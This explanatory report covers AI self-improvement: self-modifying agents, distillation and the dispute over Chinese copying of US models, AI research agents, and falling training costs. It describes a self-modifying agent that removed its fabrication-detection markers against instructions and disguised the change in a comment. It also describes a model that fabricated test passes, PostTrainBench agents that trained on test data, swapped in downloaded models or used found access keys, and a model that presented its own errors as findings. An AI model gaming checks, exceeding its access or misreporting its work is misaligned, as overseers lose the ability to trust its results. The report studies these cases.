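The Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents, so its improvement procedure is partly fixed. Later systems relax these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit its procedure for self-modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) adds the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task. But better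 scaffolds may matter less over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models already get by with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but expect harder work to need tools and external memory.

### What a good score can hide

Zhang and colleagues also set their system to search for agents that fabricated tool use less often. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a report that all the tests had passed, when no test had run.

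To catch invented results, the scaffold added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A checking function then looked for those markers in the model's text, where they could only be imitations. An agent that imitated no markers and actually used tools in every call would get the top score of 2.

One agent reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the checking function found nothing even though the invented results remained. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a "structured format", which reads like routine tidying. The best agent that had made genuine progress scored 1.67, so a search that selected on the score alone would have ranked the agent that disabled the check higher.

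This is reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to deceive. A search that tries enough changes and favours high scores will sometimes find one that raises the score without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents during self-modification, which made the gaming less frequent but didn't prevent it.

How much this matters for oversight depends on what the test covers. Google DeepMind quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, as saying that one of AlphaEvolve's chip circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Engineers can state exactly what an arithmetic circuit should compute, and an earlier AlphaEvolve circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the right function before Google adopted it. With a check like that, it matters much less whether anyone can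 explain the layout. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) likewise combines teams of AI agents with formal proof to improve algorithms for quantum computers. The safeguard for the data-centre rule is different, since engineers can inspect and debug it as ordinary readable code.

Nobody can write such a specification for everything a neural network should do. An error of 3.65 per cent on CIFAR-10 measures how often a network is wrong on pictures like those in the test, but it is a poor guide to how the network handles other pictures. Studying the winning network afterwards gives only partial answers. When Zoph and Le removed all the connections that skip layers from one of their networks, its error rose from 5.50 to 7.97 per cent. The connections therefore help, but the experiment doesn't show why this arrangement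 beat thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a system repeatedly modifies itself to score well on a benchmark that leaves out a property such as safety, its misbehaviour could get worse with each generation and its code could become harder for people to understand. They kept every version and its changes so that people could review them.

Requiring proof wouldn't solve this problem either. A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite increases the utility function that people wrote into it. If they left out something they care about, a rewrite that destroys it can still have a valid proof.

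## Training one model on the outputs of another

A search like AlphaEvolve improves the code that trains or runs a model. A finished model can also help build the next one more directly, by producing its training data. The best-known method is distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

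Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They saw that a model's probabilities for wrong answers contain useful information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot. A student trained only on the label "BMW" does not get that information. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the researchers left all 3s out of the data used for distillation. After they corrected the student's bias against that digit, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set.

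In a language model the comparison happens at every token. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the average divergence over a large amount of text.

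Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The cat slept on the". The teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.60, "bed" 0.39 and "moon" 0.01, while the student gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The divergence is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.45}+0.39\ln\frac{0.39}{0.35}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}\approx 0.185$$

The student network gives each word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes each score in proportion to the teacher's probability for that word minus the student's. The push is +0.15 for "sofa", +0.04 for "bed" and −0.19 for "moon".

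Now suppose the student sees only the word the teacher wrote, which happened to be "sofa". Training treats that word as the one right answer, so the pushes become +0.55, −0.35 and −0.20. The push against "bed" is a mistake, because the teacher also gave that word a high probability. Such mistakes average out over many examples, since the teacher writes "bed" 39 per cent of the time, but the student needs more examples to learn the same thing. Outsiders usually have to train this way. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the information that strict matching needs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3.

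Developers who do have the probabilities can also swap $P$ and $Q$ in the formula. The original order is called forward KL and the swapped one reverse KL, and they can favour different students:

| Model | sofa | bed | moon | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out student | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.432 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.233 |

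Forward KL penalises the narrow student for giving "bed" too little probability, and reverse KL penalises the spread-out student for giving "moon" too much. According to *KDFP* (2026), reverse KL can produce accurate, specialised students that lack diversity.

Developers also choose which model generates the text on which the two are compared. Using the teacher's text takes less compute because it can be generated once and reused. But a student in use has to continue from its own mistakes, which the teacher's text doesn't contain. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, which requires new text throughout training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compared the two methods on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using teachers with 8 billion weights and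 students with 1 billion. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with student-generated text and 73 per cent with teacher-generated text, although student-generated text helped with harder versions of the arithmetic task. For many purposes, teacher-generated text seems good enough, at least at this small scale.

### Synthetic text, grades and practice tasks

People now use "distillation" loosely for any training on text from a stronger model. Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data" and calls the practice arguably the most useful everyday method for improving models. Much of this work is mundane, such as using a model to clean up and refine existing data.

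AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 training examples in two languages. The researchers used these to train a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it without querying o1 again.

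A model can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning, which is called AI feedback. To score work that no simple program can check, such as an essay or advice, developers can give a language model a rubric that lists the criteria and the points each is worth. This saves human time on every answer, but an error in the rubric affects every grade. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as graders on a large scale, because the grading is messy and the models cost too much.

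Practice tasks take more work to produce than grades. A reinforcement learning environment needs a task, software in which the model can act, and a check on the result. For a coding task, that might be a buggy program and its tests, as in SWE-bench. The company employee mentioned by Toner and colleagues used AI tools to generate about a thousand environments. This saves a lot of labour if the checks are sound, but a faulty check can lead to reward hacking.

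### What a student gains and what it costs

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with smaller "student" models made by training other companies' models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four students built on Qwen2.5. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition, MATH is a collection of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

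| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored 7 points lower than R1, its teacher, on AIME and 9 points lower on GPQA. The smallest reached most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of R1's scores on AIME and GPQA, so a single benchmark can make a student look much closer to its teacher than it is on other tests.

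Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of material, compared with 30 trillion in Microsoft's main training run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so one pass through 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-weight student needs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 1/5,000 of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. This figure excludes the computation Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2.5, and the student's training material existed only because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

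Small students have improved since. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a student with 4 billion weights scored 88.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, higher than R1 had. Gains on this test need careful interpretation because it has only 30 problems and scores depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), an apparent gain of 11.7 percentage points on the same exam shrank to 0.8 under stricter answer checking. The first evaluation had cut off the model's reasoning early and taken the last number in the text as its answer.

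A better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student model that averaged 41.6 per cent on three mathematics tests learned from three teachers. A teacher that scored 60.5 per cent raised the student's score to 56.6, closing 80 per cent of the gap between them. The strongest teacher, at 71.1 per cent, raised it only to 49.4, and the third, at 62.0 per cent, raised it to 43.5.

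Epoch AI guesses that a company that trains on a stronger model's outputs can get close to that model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings on one narrow skill can be much larger. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, since some of it concerns the amount of data and some the number of weights, and neither converts easily into compute.

### The dispute over copying

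Anyone who can buy a model's answers can train on them, whether or not its developer agrees. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and of using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions. The agencies said that distillation is the core of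 these companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They advised American companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory came out. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives this some support. It reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is an open model that Thinking Machines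 could legally learn from. The ministry defended the technique but did not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if the copying stopped.

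Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in the dataset of example answers for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have much effect, although Anthropic could count only the use it had traced. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less over time, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance and requires the model to make its own attempts.

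The advisory has weaknesses too. Its list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1 and could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert, writing before the advisory, thought the timing made any influence unlikely. The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the copied data. Distillation very probably helped Chinese companies catch up, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was the main reason.

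### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A student model that matched its teacher perfectly would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and the training formula does not reward it for doing better. To surpass the teacher, the student has to learn from something other than the teacher's outputs.

A student model can learn from several teachers at once. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting weights. A single model of this kind classified 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised that to 61.1 per cent. One student of the same size as a single model, trained on the averaged predictions, reached 60.8 per cent.

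Developers now also use several specialist models to train a single student. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, each trained for one area, and a student that learns from whichever teacher fits the question. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student matched or beat the strongest teacher in most areas. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and Nvidia have also recently reported using this method.

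A developer can also train the student on only the teacher's best answers, or continue training it with reinforcement learning so that it finds solutions the teacher never produced. Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of Opus, which is normally the stronger model, and Lambert attributes much of this lead to good distillation from Opus.

### Repeated training on model output

The main worry about training each generation of models on the previous one's outputs is that rare outputs disappear. Suppose the three-word teacher writes 100 endings to "The cat slept on the", and a student copies their frequencies exactly. The chance that "moon" appears in none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the student gives "moon" a probability of zero, and no later generation that learns only from its predecessor can get the word back. A rare fact or an unusual way of solving a problem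 can disappear in the same way. Researchers call this model collapse. Larger samples slow it down, and including human-written text in every generation's training data can bring lost words back.

Even a single round of distillation can reduce variety, depending on the method. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), training with reverse KL divergence made students' outputs less varied, while forward KL made them more varied, with every teacher. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that distillation can make models more alike and worse at handling complex or unfamiliar tasks. Lambert reports many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. Yet he and other developers use synthetic data every day because it improves their models. They filter it and combine it with other training, so their experience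 doesn't contradict the mathematical argument about closed loops, where models train only on model outputs.

The damage may not show up straight away. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a student trained with reverse KL initially scored about 45 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 40 per cent for one trained with forward KL. After both went through reinforcement learning, which depends on trying different approaches, the reverse-KL student dropped to about 36 per cent, while the forward-KL student rose to 45.

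## AI agents that carry out AI research

A research agent decides what to try next, whereas in automated search and distillation, people plan the work and software repeats a fixed procedure. The agent can find a dataset, write a training script and drop an approach that isn't working. People still set the goal and supply the computers.

### One cycle of the work

The agent begins a cycle by reading the current code and the log of earlier experiments. It then forms a hypothesis, for example that a model would learn faster if the updates to its weights shrank more slowly during training. It edits the code to test this, starts a training run, and compares the result with the best one so far. If the change helped, the agent builds on it in the next cycle. Otherwise, it restores the old code. In both cases it records what it tried and what happened, because a language model can process only a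 limited amount of text at once and the scaffold has to compress the older parts of a long session. Without these notes, the agent may repeat an experiment that failed the day before.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a minimal version of this cycle as a small open-source program called autoresearch. The human provides only a page of instructions in plain English. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the design and training code of a small language model. Each run lasts five minutes on a single GPU, and a fixed program then measures the loss on held-out text. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

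Karpathy left an agent working for about two days on a model already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Karpathy then applied those changes together to a larger model, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a compute multiplier of about 1.12, measured by training time.

Testing the changes on a larger model was an important check. Among 700 attempts scored on the same text, a few will look good by luck, and five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training. Gains that carry over to a larger model are much less likely to be flukes.

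### The same test for every new Claude

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to take the same code, which trains a small AI model, and make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Jack Clark's *Import AI 455* lists the average speed-ups over the original code: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the company's essay, so the two accounts are not independent.

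Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a factor of 52 does not mean that the company can train its real models 52 times faster. Gemini's well-tuned code, for example, left AlphaEvolve little to improve. The human speed-up of 4 also came from less than a day of work, and a person with a month might achieve much more. Comparing models is more informative, because the code and the checks stayed the same while the average result rose about eighteenfold in eleven months.

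Scores have also risen on other tests of research skills. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code behind a published paper and has to get it running and answer questions about the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 per cent in October 2024 to 64.4 per cent in February 2026.

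KernelBench-Mega tests how well AI systems write kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. In a July issue of his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Clark treats it as a sign of how effective AI systems are becoming at building themselves. But he also points out that kernels are unusually easy to automate because a program can verify the result. The same is true of Anthropic's test, which compares versions by their speed and checks them for correctness.

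### Post-training a model in ten hours

Faster training code doesn't make the resulting model more capable. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to building a successor by giving each agent a small pre-trained model to improve on a benchmark, with internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. The agent got no starter code or training data. Four pre-trained models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the test, or fine-tuning any model other than the one provided.

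One published record shows Claude Opus 4.5 trying to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent checked the time and the GPU, then tested the model before training it. The model solved none of 20 problems. The agent found a public collection of programming examples, filtered out any that matched the test, and started training on all 203,178 that remained, for two passes. The run timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38 per cent complete and needed another nine hours.

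With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time training finished. The evaluation then crashed. The agent worked out that a configuration file was missing, downloaded it and measured a score of 28.7 per cent. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 per cent.

The agent handled the crash competently but planned badly. A rough estimate near the start would have shown that the first run needed almost fifteen hours in total. That run used up more than half of the time available. The whole attempt cost $4.62 for Claude and about $23 to $28 for the GPU, at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give.

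Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest agent in the study. The table compares the models this agent trained with the untrained base models and the versions that the models' developers released. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (commands for software tools) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
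| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

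The average gives each benchmark a weight proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{dev}}-s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{dev}}$ is the score of the developers' version on benchmark $i$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base model's score. Benchmarks on which the developers gained little therefore count for more. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes equals the plain average of the shares it closes on the seven benchmarks. For Opus 4.6 that is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36 per cent. Clark reports top scores of 25 to 28 per cent by April, which corresponds to 40 to 47 per cent of the gap.

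Even 36 per cent overstates what the agent achieved. On four of the seven benchmarks, the models it trained scored slightly or clearly lower than the base models did with a few worked examples in the prompt. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, which is why they score 8.5 per cent on GPQA when random guessing would give 25. Much of what the agent taught them was probably how to format an answer. The exception is BFCL, where examples in the prompt hardly helped and training raised the score from 1.5 to 75.9.

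On the BFCL benchmark, some agents beat the models' own developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, compared with 67 for Google's version, and another run brought SmolLM3-3B to 91, compared with 84 for the official version. The agents had a small fraction of the developers' computing time, since official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. But they had to improve only one skill, whereas Google needed a model that could also chat, reason and refuse dangerous requests. The agents' wins were also unreliable, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8 per cent across all its BFCL runs in OpenAI's own scaffold.

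This model's results depended heavily on the scaffold. It averaged 19.7 per cent overall in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7 per cent in an open-source one, barely above the score with no training. Later systems therefore try to organise the agent's work better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that have raised scores on PostTrainBench. DataMaster organises its attempts at data preparation as a tree and records reusable evidence from them, and AutoTrainess divides the work into explicit stages of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself produces post-training tasks for practice, so that developers can train the skill into the agent's weights.

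Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or using access keys they had found to generate training data with a paid service. A language model checked every run for test questions in the training data and for swapped models, and runs that failed received the base model's score.

A model trained on the test questions gets a score that overstates its ability, and a downloaded model's ability comes from someone else's work. But data made with the stolen access keys could produce a model that really is better. That improvement would hold up in any later test, so only a record of the agent's actions would show how the agent achieved it.

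### An open problem with no given method

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can study this now using two models of different strength. The weak model supplies the training signal for the strong one, including its mistakes, and researchers want to know how much of the strong model's ability survives.

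The measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{s-s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $s$ is the strong model's score after training with the weak supervisor, $s_{\text{floor}}$ is the weak supervisor's own score, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the floor is 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A method that recovers 23 per cent of the gap gives a score of 64.6 per cent, and one that recovers 97 per cent gives 79.4 per cent.

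Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. They worked in parallel, proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and according to Clark, a researcher also gave the agents a starting direction.

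The agents had far more time than the people, since two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours a week. This matters less than it would in a contest between humans, because a company can buy another 800 agent-hours much more easily than it can hire ten more researchers. A more serious problem is that the agents' methods did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A long search for a high score on particular models and data can find tricks that work only on them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine partly did on Polyglot. Karpathy's gains did survive a change of size, but only from one small model to a somewhat larger one. The experiment is good evidence that agents can generate and test hypotheses without help when they have a score to aim at, but weak evidence that they solved the safety problem.

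### Judging the next step

Agents in all these experiments could measure their progress, which researchers often can't do. Researchers have to decide from incomplete evidence whether to pursue an odd result or give up on an idea, with no immediate measure of whether they chose well.

Anthropic tried to test this kind of judgement on work sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked them to suggest what to do next. A separate Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and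 Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong, so any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of those comparisons. With win rates of 64 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, a model would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions, and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that.

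The models' win rates may also be inflated because the judge was a Claude model, which might be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent, or about 17 more wins out of 129, is harder to dismiss because both models were tested on the same moments.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models' judgement on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help.

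The November round tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although their index scores are nearly equal. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which strengthens the doubt about using Claude as the judge in Anthropic's comparison.

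A score of 65 per cent means that the work met 65 per cent of the grading criteria, not that the model saved 65 per cent of the labour, because someone still has to find and fix the errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion.

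According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. FrontierMath problems are fully stated and have definite answers, whereas the pilot experiment required the model to notice that its own set-up was at fault.

Only some of the tasks in Epoch AI's test resemble the work of building a model. The test also accepts or rejects the first attempt, whereas a researcher at an AI company would normally look at a draft and send it back. The results become outdated quickly, too. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

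### How long a task can be

METR uses human working time as a common scale for tasks of very different kinds. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, lets an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon" $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, for example, the agent would complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks but only 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

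Clark gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because the model was close to the limit of what existing tasks can measure. Two more doublings after April would have brought the horizon to at least 64 hours by December. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that about 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. Both figures are projections, and measuring such horizons directly requires new and much longer tasks.

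A time horizon of 12 hours refers to the difficulty of a task, which the agent may finish in 20 minutes. People often misread the measure as the time an AI system can work on its own, as Clark does when he describes its rise. Conversely, Opus 4.5 spent more than nine hours on its PostTrainBench run, but much of that was waiting for the GPU.

Clark argues that many research jobs, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours and so are short enough for current systems to handle. Reliability is the difficulty, because an agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will correctly complete a project of ten successive steps only about 11 per cent of the time. An agent can do much better if it notices and fixes its errors, as Opus 4.5 did with the missing file, but an error it misses, like the token limit in Epoch AI's experiment, ends up in the conclusions.

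Passing an automatic check is a lower standard than doing the job well. According to a March 2026 study in METR's research *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

### What agents do and what people still do

Engineering is the most automated part of AI research. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Clark thinks AI can now automate very large parts of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. "All" goes too far, because maintainers turned down half of the working code as recently as March, but AI engineering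 is clearly becoming more automated.

Agents can also carry out most experiments that a person has specified well. One Anthropic employee says that humans have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Agents are weaker at interpreting results, because one that has set up an experiment wrongly may not recognise that the result is meaningless.

Proposing experiments is partly automated. Agents do it well when they can see from a score which ideas worked, as in the study of weak supervisors. Hong and colleagues found that without a score, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments worth running. Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so more suggestions would not necessarily help.

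OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month it said it had done so (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*). The best agents in late 2026 work much as an intern does, on questions that someone else has chosen and with someone to check the results.

People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic calls this research taste, and suspects that models will acquire it as they acquired the ability to explain jokes. The best evidence for this so far is the models' improvement at the 129 detours. On the 127 strong decisions, the researchers still did better than the models about four times out of five.

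## What "cheaper" means for AI systems

"Cheaper" can refer to three quantities. The fixed-capability cost is the cost of building a system that reaches a specified, unchanging level of performance. The frontier cost is the cost of building the most capable system at a given time. The price of running a finished model is what a user pays to have it do a given piece of work. The fixed-capability cost and the price of running a finished model are falling quickly, while the frontier cost rises every year.

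### The cost of reaching a fixed level

If the cost of reaching a given level halves at regular intervals, it follows the formula

$$C(t)=C_0\times 2^{-t/h}$$

where $C_0$ is the cost at the start, $C(t)$ is the cost after time $t$, and $h$ is the halving time. The best-known estimate of $h$ is eight months, from research by Ho and others that Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. It describes how fast the computation needed for pre-training fell between 2012 and 2023.

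With a halving time of eight months, the result of a $10 million training run costs $3.5 million to match after one year, $1.25 million after two and about $55,000 after five. The cost falls by a factor of $2^{12/8}$, or 2.8, each year. These figures assume that the price of computation stays the same, so cheaper chips would lower them further.

GPT-2 is a rare case where we know the training cost of both the original model and a recent one that matches it. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at $8 per chip per hour, which comes to about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models, beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after three hours on eight H100 processors. That run cost about $73, according to Karpathy's account, quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years,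 or 2.5 a year, which means it halved every nine months on average.

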